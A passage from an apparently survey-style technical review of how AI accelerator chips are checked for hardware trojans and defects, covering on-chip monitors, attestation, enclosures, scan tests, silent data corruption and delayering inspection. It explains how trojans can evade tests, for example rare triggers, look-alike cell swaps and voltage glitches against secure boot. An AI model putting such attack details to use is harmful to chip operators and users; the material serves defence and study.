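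MacLeR is an earlier attempt to make monitoring lightweight by using fewer electrical connections. Previous methods needed a separate connection out of the chip's package for each component they measured. Khalid and colleagues copied each component's current with small circuits called current mirrors, then sent the copies out one after another through a single connection. A small neural network outside the chip classified each reading as normal or abnormal for the instruction in progress.

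The sensors measure a processor that the designer trusts. Blocks from outside vendors share its power supply, so a trojan in one of them can disturb the trusted processor's power use. In simulations of a chip with four open-source LEON3 processors, the detector was right 96.3% of the time. Accuracy fell by up to nine percentage points after ten simulated years of ageing.

The accuracy figure is less impressive than it looks, because only 1,000 of every 100,000 readings in the tests of individual trojans came from an active trojan. A detector that never raised an alarm would have been 99% accurate. The monitor's area and power overheads are also uncertain. The paper's abstract puts them at 0.025% and under 0.07%, while its introduction puts them at 0.15% and under 1%. The stated area of about 7 square micrometres fits neither percentage, because either would make the whole four-processor chip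 smaller than 0.03 square millimetres.

Sharing a connection is still a sensible way to save money, though it means measuring one stage of the processor at a time. Khalid and colleagues accept that this could miss a short event, but they expect most trojans to stay active for more than a couple of clock cycles.

### Who watches the monitor?

An attacker who can alter a chip may also be able to alter its monitor. Rahaman and colleagues argue that BARE-AI is much harder to attack than the model it protects. The model's weights fill tens or hundreds of megabytes of ordinary memory, where repeated reading can flip bits. BARE-AI's data fills only a few kilobytes, in a type of on-chip memory without this weakness. Only trusted firmware can change BARE-AI's settings.

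They also say that the monitor is small enough to protect with extra copies at almost no overhead, but building three copies of the classifier instead of one would add about 0.086 square millimetres by their figures. On the smallest accelerator, that would raise BARE-AI's total share of the area from 3.5% to about 7.3%, well above the headline figure of under 4%.

None of this helps if the foundry is the attacker. The foundry could add a trojan to the accelerator and alter the monitor to report normal readings whenever the trojan is active. Rahaman and colleagues state that a trojan added during design or manufacture could bypass any monitor on the same die. Extra copies of the monitor would not help, because the same foundry would make them all.

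A monitor can also be genuine but too slow to stop an attack. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* describes an attack in which researchers lowered an FPGA's supply voltage so quickly that the on-chip voltage monitor could not erase the memory in time. The chip stopped working but kept its data, which gave the attacker unlimited time to extract it.

Putting the monitor on a separate die allows a different company to make it, so an attacker would have to compromise two supply chains. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a "guarantee processor" that would sit between the AI chip and the rest of the system and examine everything that passes in or out. Its design would ideally be open source, so outsiders could audit it. But a separate processor has less access to the main chip's internal signals than a monitor on the same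 die, and an attacker might disconnect it or feed it false signals. Petrie and Aarne note that putting it on the main die would make such interference much harder.

External equipment offers the most independence, because an operator can buy a power meter from an unrelated company and attach it without changing the chip. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power from outside, and the same approach would work on chips already in use. External measurement is less precise, however, because a small trojan is hard to detect in the chip's total power. MacLeR falls between these options because its neural network is outside the chip but its current sensors are inside, where the foundry could alter them.

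### Signed statements from the chip

Attestation, another way to check a device, relies on a secret key that the maker gives each chip during manufacture. The maker publishes or certifies the matching public key. When the chip starts, a small part of it called the root of trust computes a hash of the firmware before the firmware runs. A verifier then sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number together with the hash. The verifier uses the public key to confirm the signature and compares the hash with the approved values. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old signed response.

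Attestation at start-up is good at detecting unapproved firmware and counterfeit chips that lack a valid key. It also takes little effort to run, since it requires no statistical comparison and causes few false alarms. But the signature proves only that someone used the chip's key. If the foundry adds a trojan elsewhere on the die, the altered chip still has a genuine key, and its report that the firmware is correct can still be accurate. Attestation at start-up also cannot detect changes made to the weights afterwards.

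Every later check depends on the root of trust. Many chips use it for secure boot, in which the chip runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which someone replaces the firmware and disturbs the supply voltage just as the chip checks the signature. A chip without protection against this may accept the replacement. An attacker with physical access can also forge attestation reports. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) did this in *DDRop* on Intel's TDX system, using a small device attached to a server's memory.

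An identity fingerprint can support attestation because it does not rely on a stored key. An owner who extracted a chip's attestation key could put it in another device, but that device would also have to reproduce the original chip's physical traits to pass the fingerprint check.

### Enclosures and AMD's protection die

Physical barriers make tampering harder or leave evidence of it. O'Gara and colleagues call a barrier tamper-evident if an inspector can quickly and cheaply notice an attack, and tamper-respondent if it triggers an action such as deleting secret keys. A seal that breaks when someone opens a server is tamper-evident. A tamper-respondent enclosure might contain sensors that measure its electrical resistance and capacitance, which change when someone drills or cuts into it.

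The right type of enclosure depends on its purpose. Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for checking how an owner has used a chip, because an owner who tampered with it would risk discovery at the next inspection. A promise about future use needs a stronger enclosure, because an owner who no longer minded being caught could break the seal. That enclosure would have to disable the chip before the owner got through.

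Enclosures are difficult to fit around data-centre chips. O'Gara and colleagues point out that researchers developed much of the existing technology for smart cards and other low-power devices, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and needs strong cooling. A sealed enclosure also prevents repairs. Even so, AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026) advises customers to consider tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures where the risk of physical attack is high.

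The back of a chip is an attractive target because infrared light passes through silicon, while metal wiring covers the transistors from the front. AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026) reports that researchers used an optical attack through the back to recover configuration data that should have stayed encrypted. The affected chips were older FPGAs, which AMD said were never meant to resist such attacks.

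On 12 November 2026, AMD announced its Versal TR chips, which are meant to resist physical attacks. They combine processors, AI circuits and programmable logic in one device. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, AMD bonds a second die containing sensors over the whole back of the main die. The chip will not start if someone has removed the protection die or tampered with it. Separate circuits detect sudden disturbances in the supply voltage, including on two supply lines at once.

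*AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) lists the intended customers as defence, critical infrastructure, data-centre networking and financial technology. Many of them now build their own protection from enclosures and extra chips. The protection die could save them space and design work, and it avoids enclosing the whole board. AMD expects to supply the first samples in the second half of 2027 and begin production in the first half of 2028, so outsiders cannot test it yet. The die protects AMD's own Versal chips and cannot be added to a GPU that is already in use.

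### Which protection detects which alteration

The table compares these protections with the three types of fingerprint. It assumes that each protection works as intended and that nobody has compromised the root of trust.

| Protection | Added circuit | Substituted or counterfeit chip | Physical tampering after sale | Corrupted memory or firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity fingerprint | No, if present at enrolment | Yes | Only if it changes the measured trait | No |
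| Circuit fingerprint | If its effect stands out from process variation | Often, if the circuit differs | If it leaves a measurable change | No |
| Behaviour fingerprint | If the payload is active and has a measurable effect | If the chip behaves differently | If it disturbs the chip's operation | If the damage is large enough |
| Signed attestation | No | Yes, if the chip lacks a valid key | Usually not | Yes for firmware at start-up, but not for later changes |
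| Tamper-evident enclosure | No | If someone swaps the chip after sealing | Yes, if the attacker disturbs the enclosure | No, if the attack is remote |
| Versal TR protection die | No | No | Yes, for attacks through the back of the die | No |

Fingerprinting is most useful against malicious circuits added before sale. Attestation and physical barriers reveal almost nothing about these circuits, because both depend on the maker having delivered a sound chip. Circuit and behaviour fingerprints at least test whether the chip is sound, though nobody has shown that they can find a small trojan in a data-centre chip.

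Attestation usually takes fewer resources as a first check for substituted chips and altered firmware. A behaviour fingerprint adds protection after start-up, when the attestation result may be out of date. An operator worried mainly about theft or tampering in a remote building might gain more from a sealed enclosure than from either.

### Two layers that each miss 10%

O'Gara and colleagues recommend layering several defences so that an attacker has to get past all of them. How much a second layer helps depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. If the first layer misses a share a of all alterations, and the second misses a share c of those that got past the first, then together they miss:

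missed by both = a × c

Suppose that each layer misses 10% of altered chips when tested alone. Out of 1,000 altered chips, the first layer misses 100. If the layers fail independently, the second misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of the altered chips get past both. If those 100 chips are also harder for the second layer to detect and it misses half of them, 50 get through, or 5%. If it misses all 100, the second layer adds nothing and the combined miss rate stays at 10%.

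Dependence between layers is easy to overlook because each layer's own score may look good. Two power sensors might be tested on 1,000 trojans, 80 of which draw too little current for either to detect. Each sensor also misses 20 of the other 920 at random. Each has a miss rate of 10%, but both miss the same 80 trojans and, on average, less than one of the others. Together they therefore miss about 8%, and a third sensor of the same kind would hardly reduce that.

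The calculation also assumes that attackers choose alterations in the same proportions as the researchers who tested the layers. An attacker who knew about both sensors would pick one of the 80 trojans that the sensors miss, so the miss rate for that attacker would be 100%.

More layers can also mean more false alarms. If each layer wrongly flags 2% of sound chips and the errors are independent, an operator who investigates every alarm from either layer will investigate almost 4% of sound chips. Investigating only chips that both layers flag avoids nearly all of these false alarms, but catches only 81% of altered chips instead of 99%.

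Protections that measure different things may still depend on the same component. BARE-AI tracks the model's calculations, while attestation checks the firmware. But BARE-AI takes its settings from trusted firmware, and Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who took over that firmware could change them. A voltage disturbance that defeated secure boot could therefore let the attacker disable both protections. An external power meter would keep working after such an attack, but the attack might not change the chip's power use enough for the meter to detect it.

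## Why some chips cannot be fully tested

Monitors and enclosures would matter much less if a buyer could test a chip completely on the day it arrived. Nobody can do that with a modern AI chip, for up to five reasons:

- The chip has more possible states than anyone could try.
- The tester cannot reach the signals inside the chip.
- The calculation has no exact correct output to compare with the chip's answer.
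- A thorough test would take too much time or money.
- The test would destroy the chip, as opening it layer by layer does.

These obstacles need different remedies, because a faster tester does not help someone who cannot reach the chip's internal signals, and full access does not reduce the number of states to test.

### Factory tests and scan chains

Manufacturers test finished chips in two main ways, according to *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025). System-level tests run programs on the chip and check the answers. Scan tests use extra wiring that the designer adds for testing.

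A chip keeps its intermediate results in storage elements, each of which holds one bit. In test mode, a scan chain connects these elements end to end. The tester then works in three steps:

1. The tester feeds a pattern of 1s and 0s into the chain, one bit per clock cycle, until every element holds the intended value.
2. The chip runs normally, usually for a single cycle, so that its gates calculate from those values and the elements store the results.
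3. The tester shifts the results out of the chain and compares them with the expected ones.

Scan chains give the tester control over bits deep inside the chip that an ordinary program might never set to the required values.

Software generates the patterns from a list of possible faults. The simplest is the stuck-at fault, in which a wire always carries 0 or always carries 1. An AND gate, for example, should output 1 only when both inputs are 1. The tester can detect an output stuck at 0 by setting both inputs to 1, and an output stuck at 1 by setting at least one input to 0.

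Test coverage is the share of listed faults that the patterns would reveal. If the patterns would reveal 9.9 million of 10 million listed faults, coverage is 99%.

Real defects often behave differently from the faults on the list. Mitra and colleagues describe the stuck-at model as grossly inaccurate. They cite an estimate that, for defects that do not depend on timing, more than 90% of detections cannot be explained by the fault models. The test patterns caught those defects largely by luck, so 99% fault coverage does not mean that the test catches 99% of defective chips.

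Time also limits testing. Mitra and colleagues say that manufacturers often consider it impractical to test a chip for more than several minutes. But some defects appear only at a particular combination of voltage, temperature and clock speed. With ten settings of each, there would be 1,000 combinations, and a two-minute test at every one would take about 33 hours.

### Why fault coverage leaves out trojans

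The fault list covers accidental defects that could occur in the intended circuit. If a foundry adds a trojan, the extra gates are not in the design, so their faults are not on the list. The test patterns can then reach 100% coverage without activating the trojan.

If a designer or block vendor put the trojan into the design, the list does include its wires. But the software computes the expected results from that same altered design, so a chip that behaves exactly as the design specifies will pass.

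Scan chains still make a trojan harder to hide. Some combinations of internal values almost never occur in normal use, but a tester who suspects that one of them triggers a trojan can set it directly. If a foundry added its own storage elements to the chain, the chain would be longer and the tester would notice. The foundry could leave them out of the chain, but then the tester could not set them directly.

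### Waking a trigger by chance

A tester who does not know what the trigger is can try random inputs. Suppose that each input has a probability p of activating it. The chance that one input fails is 1 − p, and if the inputs are independent, the chance that all N of them fail is (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

chance of waking the trigger = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each random input has probability p of activating the trigger, it takes an average of 1/p inputs to activate it. If the trigger requires particular values on 64 wires, and each wire is equally likely to carry 0 or 1, then p is 1/2⁶⁴, or about 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰.

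| Wires the trigger checks | Average number of random tests | Average time at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 0.07 milliseconds |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds |
| 48 | 281 trillion | 3.3 days |
| 64 | 18 billion billion | 585 years |

Ten years of testing at this speed would have a 1.7% chance of activating the 64-wire trigger. Testing 1,000 chips at once would activate it in about seven months on average, if every chip contained the same trojan.

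A billion tests a second is also very fast for an AI chip if each test is a complete run of a neural network. At 1,000 runs a second, finding even the 32-wire trigger would take 50 days on average. An attacker can lengthen the search by choosing wires that rarely carry the required value. If each of 20 independent wires carried its required value only 1% of the time, p would be 10⁻⁴⁰.

The formula does not apply to a trigger that counts operations. To activate one, the tester has to run the chip long enough without resetting the count.

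### Directed tests and proofs

Someone who has the design can avoid most of this search. In directed test generation, software picks a rare condition in the circuit and works backwards to find inputs that would produce it. For a simple 64-wire trigger, it might need one test instead of 18 billion billion random ones. Finding those inputs gets harder when the condition depends on a long sequence of earlier events.

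Formal verification replaces trials with mathematical proof. An engineer writes a property the circuit must always have, such as "the multiplier's output equals the product of its inputs". A program called a model checker tries to prove that the property holds in every state the circuit can reach. If the property fails, the program can produce a sequence of inputs that breaks it. The model checker analyzes large groups of states at once, so it can find a 64-wire trigger without trying the values one by one.

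Even so, the number of states soon becomes unmanageable. A circuit with 1,000 storage elements has about 10³⁰¹ possible combinations of stored bits, and an AI chip has far more elements. Engineers therefore usually verify one block at a time and make assumptions about what the other blocks will send it. A trojan that depends on several blocks may violate those assumptions.

A proof also covers only the property someone wrote down. Proving that a multiplier always gives the right product would rule out a trojan that falsifies its results, but not one that copies its inputs to another wire. The proof applies to the design files, so a foundry could still manufacture a different circuit.

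### A check that always starts from the beginning

*FINN-Tro* shows how a verification step can be incomplete even when the tester has the whole design. FINN is an open-source program that turns a neural network into a circuit for an FPGA. At selected stages, it simulates the circuit and compares the output with a reference.

The simulation handles only one input and resets the circuit before each check, so a malicious change that activates only after several calculations has no effect during the test. The researchers assumed that an attacker controlled part of the conversion software, and made changes that first took effect on the fifth calculation. The most damaging version cut accuracy on handwritten digits from 92.96% to 10.12%, about the same as random guessing. The chip's power use stayed within 9 milliwatts, or about half a percent, of the original's 1.6 watts.

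Testing five inputs in a row without a reset would have exposed this particular change, but an attacker could set the count to a billion instead. A formal proof that the circuit matches the model for any number of consecutive inputs would rule out such changes, though it would be much harder to produce than a simulation of one input.

### What AI adds to verification

Writing properties and planning tests takes experts a lot of time. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of large language models for this work. The models can list the parts of a design that need protection, suggest possible attacks on them, and write tests and formal properties. Some systems also measure which behaviours the existing tests exercise and generate new inputs for the rest.

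Hasan and colleagues consider test planning one of the most practical near-term uses, because a plan is structured and an engineer can review it. They are more cautious about generated properties, which are useful only if they compile, run correctly and meaningfully restrict the design. A model checker will prove a property that could never be false, but that proof is no evidence of security. So although the checker protects against faulty reasoning, someone still has to choose properties worth proving.

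The survey includes a case study of NVDLA, the open-source Nvidia accelerator that Yan and colleagues used to test UniGuard. An automated workflow examined the module that receives configuration commands and forwards them to the rest of the accelerator. The workflow found that the module does not check whether the sender has permission, then generated tests to confirm this. In simulation, the module accepted all 31 test requests. Thirty reached the accelerator's internal units, and the other went to an unused address.

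This is a security hole only if the rest of the chip lets untrusted senders reach the module. The study is good evidence that AI can speed up a focused review, but it gives no estimate of how many weaknesses the workflow would miss. The weakness it found was a missing check in the original design, not a trojan. The method also needs the source code, which the makers of most commercial AI chips keep secret.

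### When two sound chips disagree

A test normally compares the chip's output with a known correct answer, but an AI calculation may have more than one acceptable answer. Chips round numbers as they work, so the order of additions can change the result. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again. But if the chip adds the two 1s first, it gets 256 + 2 = 258.

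A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order may vary between runs, which can change the result and hide a hardware fault. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied defective GPUs that the Chinese technology company ByteDance had used to train language models. They found that changing the number of GPUs in a test run altered the results more than a faulty GPU did.

They fixed the order of every operation, so that healthy GPUs with the same inputs produced identical bits. In production this changed the time for each training step by less than 0.01%. An operator who controls the software can therefore often remove this obstacle on a digital chip, but it is harder to remove on a chip that calculates with physical quantities such as current.

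### Chips that calculate with spikes and currents

A neuromorphic chip imitates some features of the brain. It runs a spiking neural network, whose neurons communicate through short electrical pulses called spikes. *On the Trustworthiness of Spiking Neural Networks and Neuromorphic Systems* (Spyrou, Stratigopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes each neuron as keeping a running total that rises when a spike arrives and decays between spikes. When the total reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike of its own, resets and briefly does not respond to new inputs.

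A small physical difference between chips can have a large effect, because the timing of spikes can carry information. Suppose that each incoming spike adds 0.4 to a neuron's total, 0.1 leaks away every millisecond, and the neuron fires when the total reaches 1. If spikes arrive at 1, 2 and 3 milliseconds, the total rises to 0.4, then 0.7, then 1.0, and the neuron fires. In another chip, where process variation has raised the threshold to 1.02, the same neuron does not fire at 3 milliseconds. It fires a millisecond late if a fourth spike arrives at 4 milliseconds, and does not fire at all if no more spikes arrive.

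A late spike could therefore come from a defect, a deliberate change or ordinary variation, and the network may still reach the right answer. In simulations that Spyrou and colleagues review, neurons that fired constantly did the most damage, while dead neurons and altered timing did less. A factory that rejected every chip with a slightly late spike would throw away many usable ones.

In-memory chips have a similar problem. They compute in the same cells that store the weights, which saves the energy of moving data. One type uses memristors, components whose electrical conductance can represent a weight. The chip applies a voltage for each input, each cell passes a current equal to the voltage times its conductance, and a shared wire adds the currents.

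A weight of zero should contribute nothing, but a memristor always conducts a little. If its lowest conductance is 1% of its highest, and 256 cells on one wire all hold zero, then turning every input on produces 2.56 times the current of one cell at full conductance, although the correct answer is zero. Conductance also drifts over time, and reading a cell can change it, so the same chip may later give a different result for the same input.

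Designers can correct for part of this error, but a tester still has to accept a range of outputs. An altered chip whose results stay within that range will pass.

### Short tests for spiking chips

The most obvious test is to load a network onto the chip and run a large set of examples. Spyrou and colleagues argue that this takes too long, because mass production allows only a few seconds per chip. They add that it leaves some circuits unused, so a customer who loads a different network may encounter a fault that the test missed.

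Researchers have therefore looked for small sets of inputs that reveal many faults. One method chooses examples that the network classifies correctly but with low confidence, since even a slight fault is likely to change the answer. Another adds adversarial examples, which also lie close to the boundary between two answers. These methods usually need tens to hundreds of inputs, and testing each input takes as long as a normal run of the network. Finding the inputs also requires many slow simulations of faulty networks.

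A more compact method adjusts a single input until it activates as many neurons as possible and makes disturbances likely to reach the output. The test lasts only about as long as a few ordinary examples but has high fault coverage. The chip can store the test in memory and repeat it whenever the chip is idle.

A tester can also estimate a chip's accuracy by running only a few examples, recording when each output neuron first fires, and using a statistical model to predict accuracy on the full set. This works only for errors in the weights, so the tester has to rule out other faults first, since they can make the prediction misleading.

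Designers can also build tests into the chip:

- A small counter records how many spikes a neuron sends without receiving any. If the counter overflows, the neuron is probably stuck firing.
- Another circuit raises an alarm if a neuron's running total stays above the threshold for more than two clock cycles.
- A signal generator can drive a neuron through all its normal firing patterns while a second circuit checks that none is missing.
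- A classifier on the chip can learn the usual number of spikes from each neuron and then pass or fail new readings.

The classifier is close to a behaviour fingerprint such as BARE-AI's, with spike counts in place of layer statistics.

High coverage again depends on the fault list, which normally contains faulty neurons and connections. In an experiment on an FPGA, bit flips in other parts of the chip also did serious damage. Errors in the memory that routes spikes could produce a completely different network.

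Chaudhuri, Chen and Chakrabarty (2023), in *Recent Advances in Testing Techniques for AI Hardware Accelerators*, found that the importance of a fault varies with its type, its location and the program the chip is running. Manufacturers can save time by testing mainly for the faults that matter most. This is sensible for accidental faults, but an attacker who knows the test plan can target the places that go untested.

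### Renting a GPU from a cloud provider

A customer who rents a proprietary GPU through the cloud can run programs on it and examine the outputs, but cannot open the package, hold a probe over it, read the design or use its scan chains. The customer's next session may also be on a different GPU.

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much more a chip's maker can do than a customer. The team, most of whom worked at Nvidia, simulated stuck-at faults in the individual gates of a data-centre GPU while it ran 63 small programs. This took more than three million hours of simulator time. A customer with the same budget could not repeat the work without Nvidia's gate-level design.

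The results help explain why simple output checks are inadequate. Only 1.01% of the wrong results were infinities or "not a number", error values that software can easily detect, and the rest looked like ordinary numbers.

Owning a GPU is only of limited help in finding its defects. Zheng and colleagues compared defective GPUs with healthy ones and found no useful difference in their performance counters, status registers, error reports, clock speeds or temperature limits. When they added software to record intermediate results, two of the defective GPUs made fewer errors, possibly because the extra work changed the timing of the calculation.

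Some manufacturers now let operators run scan tests after installation. The system stores the test patterns in flash, applies them while part of the chip is idle, and can receive new patterns later. Mitra and colleagues list versions from Amazon, Intel and Nvidia. In one research design, the method added about 1% to chip area, 1% to power and 3% to running time. Such testing gives the operator some of the factory's test access without revealing the chip's design, but the operator has to trust whoever supplied the patterns and expected results. A cloud customer also has to trust the provider's report.

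### Chips that pass and then compute wrongly

Large operators have direct evidence of how much factory tests miss. Mitra and colleagues estimate that around 5,000 of every million chips in Google's data centres turn out to be defective after passing the factory's tests, while the industry expects 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million cause silent data corruption, which means they produce wrong results without a crash or error message. The figures for 11 computing platforms range from 318 to 1,857 per million. Meta (2025) reports a similar rate, about one fault per thousand devices.

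*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest figures for GPUs. The monitoring system it describes, Aegis, rechecked selected calculations during language-model training at ByteDance. Over 35 million GPU-hours, Aegis found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs, which is about one faulty GPU every 11 days on a cluster of 10,000. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure in training.

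| Operator | Hardware | Silent data corruption found |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Mitra and colleagues, 2025) | Several types of processor | About 1,000 chips per million over their lifetime |
| Meta (2025) | Data-centre devices, including AI accelerators | About 1 fault per 1,000 devices |
| ByteDance (Lei and colleagues, 2026) | GPUs for training language models | 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours |

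The rows measure different things, so they do not show which operator has the most reliable hardware. The figures are also likely to be too low, because they leave out undetected errors. Aegis missed at least one faulty GPU, which was revealed by an unexplained training failure or another check.

ByteDance tested all its GPUs before using them for training. Lei and colleagues later ran the vendor's diagnostic tests on eight faulty machines that had passed this screening, and the tests caught only two. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs at the same company and found that three standard offline tests detected between 20% and 37.5% of the defective GPUs in their comparison.

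Many of these faults appear only with certain data. One GPU made mistakes when multiplying numbers in some ranges but not in others. Meta also reports faults that depend on the data in its own hardware, where a test of every possible data value would be impractically large.

Even the same data may not trigger the fault every time. Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times on a faulty GPU, with identical settings, and only one run went wrong. The formula for waking a trigger also applies here. If the true rate is 2% per run, ten runs would have an 18% chance of revealing the fault, and a tester would need 149 runs for a 95% chance. Some of the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied failed in only one replay out of 100 million.

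A chip can also develop faults after passing a test. Zheng and colleagues found that a quarter of the faults they traced appeared during testing before deployment, another quarter in the first two months of use, and about 40% around a year after installation. They attribute these late faults to gradual wear from heavy computation. Meta therefore repeats its tests throughout a device's life, with one set covering its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days.

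The most effective methods use the real workload as the test. Zheng and colleagues replay the training steps that led to a suspicious result on two groups of GPUs and look for the first difference. This has identified 40 defective GPUs. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) repeats individual instructions within a program and compares the results. This works because hard-to-catch defects tend to give inconsistent answers to the same calculation. In trials on more than 3,000 servers, it found 39% more defective machines than the programs' own checks.

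Repeating a calculation is a weaker test for trojans than for accidental defects, because a trojan can give the same wrong answer both times, even on two GPUs if both contain it. Other methods that catch accidental defects well may also catch few deliberate changes.

Accidental defects also make altered chips harder to recognise. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips, ten of which were altered, about 100 others would compute wrongly because of defects at Google's rate. Even a perfect detector of wrong answers would find about ten defective chips for every altered one.

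Few operators could then tell them apart. Google replaces most defective chips without a full diagnosis because investigating them costs too much. It returns fewer than 10% to their makers for detailed analysis, and the makers cannot reproduce the problem in 36% of those. There is no evidence that any of these chips contained a trojan, but one that did could easily end up among the unexplained failures.

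## What opening a sample of chips shows about the rest

An inspector can settle many doubts about a suspicious chip by opening it and comparing the circuit with its design. A trojan takes up the same space whether or not it has been triggered, so this check can find one that stays dormant through every other test. However, opening a chip usually destroys it, so the inspector can open only a sample and has to draw conclusions from it about the chips that remain in use.

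### How a laboratory opens a chip

Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, survey 187 papers on recovering a circuit from finished hardware. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The laboratory removes the package, with acid if it is plastic or by milling if several dies sit under a metal lid.
2. It cuts through one chip to learn the thickness and material of each layer.
3. It strips another chip layer by layer, using chemicals, polishing or a beam of ions. The surface has to stay flat, or the tool will damage the next layer in one place before clearing the current layer in another.
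4. A scanning electron microscope, which forms images with electrons instead of light, photographs each layer in small overlapping tiles.
5. Software joins the tiles, lines up the layers and identifies the gates and wires.

The inspector can then compare the recovered circuit with the design, but the chip will never work again because the laboratory has ground or dissolved away much of it. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) mentions two less destructive methods. X-rays can image an intact chip in detail, but so far this requires a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. Infrared images show much less detail.

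### Forty changes among 3.4 million cells

Public tests of this kind of inspection are rare. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) reported a test of four chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre generations of manufacturing. These figures refer roughly to the smallest structure a factory could reliably produce.

Thorben Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research, so the group had both the chips and their design files. Nobody could add a trojan to a finished chip, so Moos edited the design files, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. The other researchers then had to find his changes without knowing where he had made them.

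The changes involved standard cells, the small ready-made circuits, such as single logic gates, that engineers assemble into a chip. Each chip had ten changes at random positions. In four places, the chip had a working cell where the edited file listed only filler, as if a foundry had added a gate. In the other six, the chip had a different type of cell from the one in the file.

The searchers milled away the package and etched the silicon from the back until they reached the lowest layer, which contains the cells. They had to photograph only that layer, but the image of the 65 nm chip alone consisted of 4,225 tiles. Software matched the images to the design file and cropped out each cell. It checked the places that should have held filler for vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots. It also compared each working cell with a sample image of a cell of the same type.

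| Chip | Cells | Added cells found | False alarms | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 4 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 17 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 36 hours |

In total, the searchers found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, or about one for every 6,600 cells. A person can check 517 images by eye. Dust or debris affected 161 cells, and at 28 nm a single speck can hide a whole row.

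All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Puschner and colleagues suggested that they were missed because the images were noisier and because the larger set of cell types at 28 nm included more that looked alike. That chip had only six replaced cells, so the true detection rate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 88%.

Photographing the cells is still far more sensitive than any circuit fingerprint. HAMLOCK's smaller trojan would cover roughly the area of 60 average cells on the 40 nm chip, where the searchers found every change to a single cell. But they photographed only the cells, so they would have missed a trojan that rerouted the wires above them.

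The comparison also needs a trustworthy design file. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout contains no trojan, which is reasonable for a company that suspects only its foundry. But Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues point out in *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (2023) that some companies also hire an outside firm to produce the layout. A trojan from that firm would be in the file as well as the chip. A customer who buys a proprietary GPU normally has no layout file.

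### Gates that look alike

Dorschel and colleagues, some of whom worked on the 2023 study, reanalysed its images to find out whether better images would solve the problem. They described each type of cell by the positions of its vias, averaged over 50 examples to remove noise. They scored the similarity of two cells as the share of their vias that line up, so 12 matching vias out of 16 give a score of 0.75.

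This method detected all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the original search missed. False alarms fell from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip and from 136 to 30 on the 90 nm chip. On the 65 nm chip they rose from 6 to more than 5,000, because the software mistook bright flaws in the images for vias.

The perfect score depends on the changes in the test, which Moos placed without looking for the best disguise. Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells on the 28 nm chip that do different jobs but have identical via patterns, so a sharper picture of the vias would not help to tell them apart. The 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one such pair each, and the 65 nm chip had some that were nearly identical. Most of these pairs consist of a gate and its opposite, such as an inverter, which reverses a signal, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged.

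Dorschel and colleagues altered the layout of Ibex, an open-source processor, to show what an attacker could do with these pairs. Two swaps in a 28 nm version, or three in a 65 nm version, gave every program full access to protected memory. They did not manufacture the altered design. This trojan is always active, so a test that tried to read protected memory without permission would expose it. A trojan with a hidden trigger would need more swaps.

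A designer can guard against such swaps by leaving the look-alike cells out of the chip. An attacker could still insert one, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Excluding nine cell types from the 28 nm version of Ibex increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. The cells have to be left out before manufacture, so this doesn't protect chips already in use.

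### Trojans made by changing the doping

Some trojans leave even the layout intact. Factories add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts. Depending on the dopant, a region becomes n-type or p-type, and a transistor works only with the right arrangement of the two. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) proposed changing the dopants in existing transistors so that a gate keeps its shape but behaves differently. The trojan needs no extra gates or wires.

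They applied the idea to the design of a random number generator in Intel processors, where a hidden weakness could make encryption keys easier to guess. Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans* quotes their claim that such trojans resist detection by "fine-grain optical inspection" and by comparison with reference chips.

The idea of a dopant-level trojan first appeared in 2013. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that a laboratory can see the difference in doping. They stripped a test chip down to its contact layer, where metal connections meet the transistors. Under an electron microscope, the contacts looked brighter or darker depending on the doping beneath them, an effect called passive voltage contrast. They could distinguish all four combinations of doping that the trojan might use.

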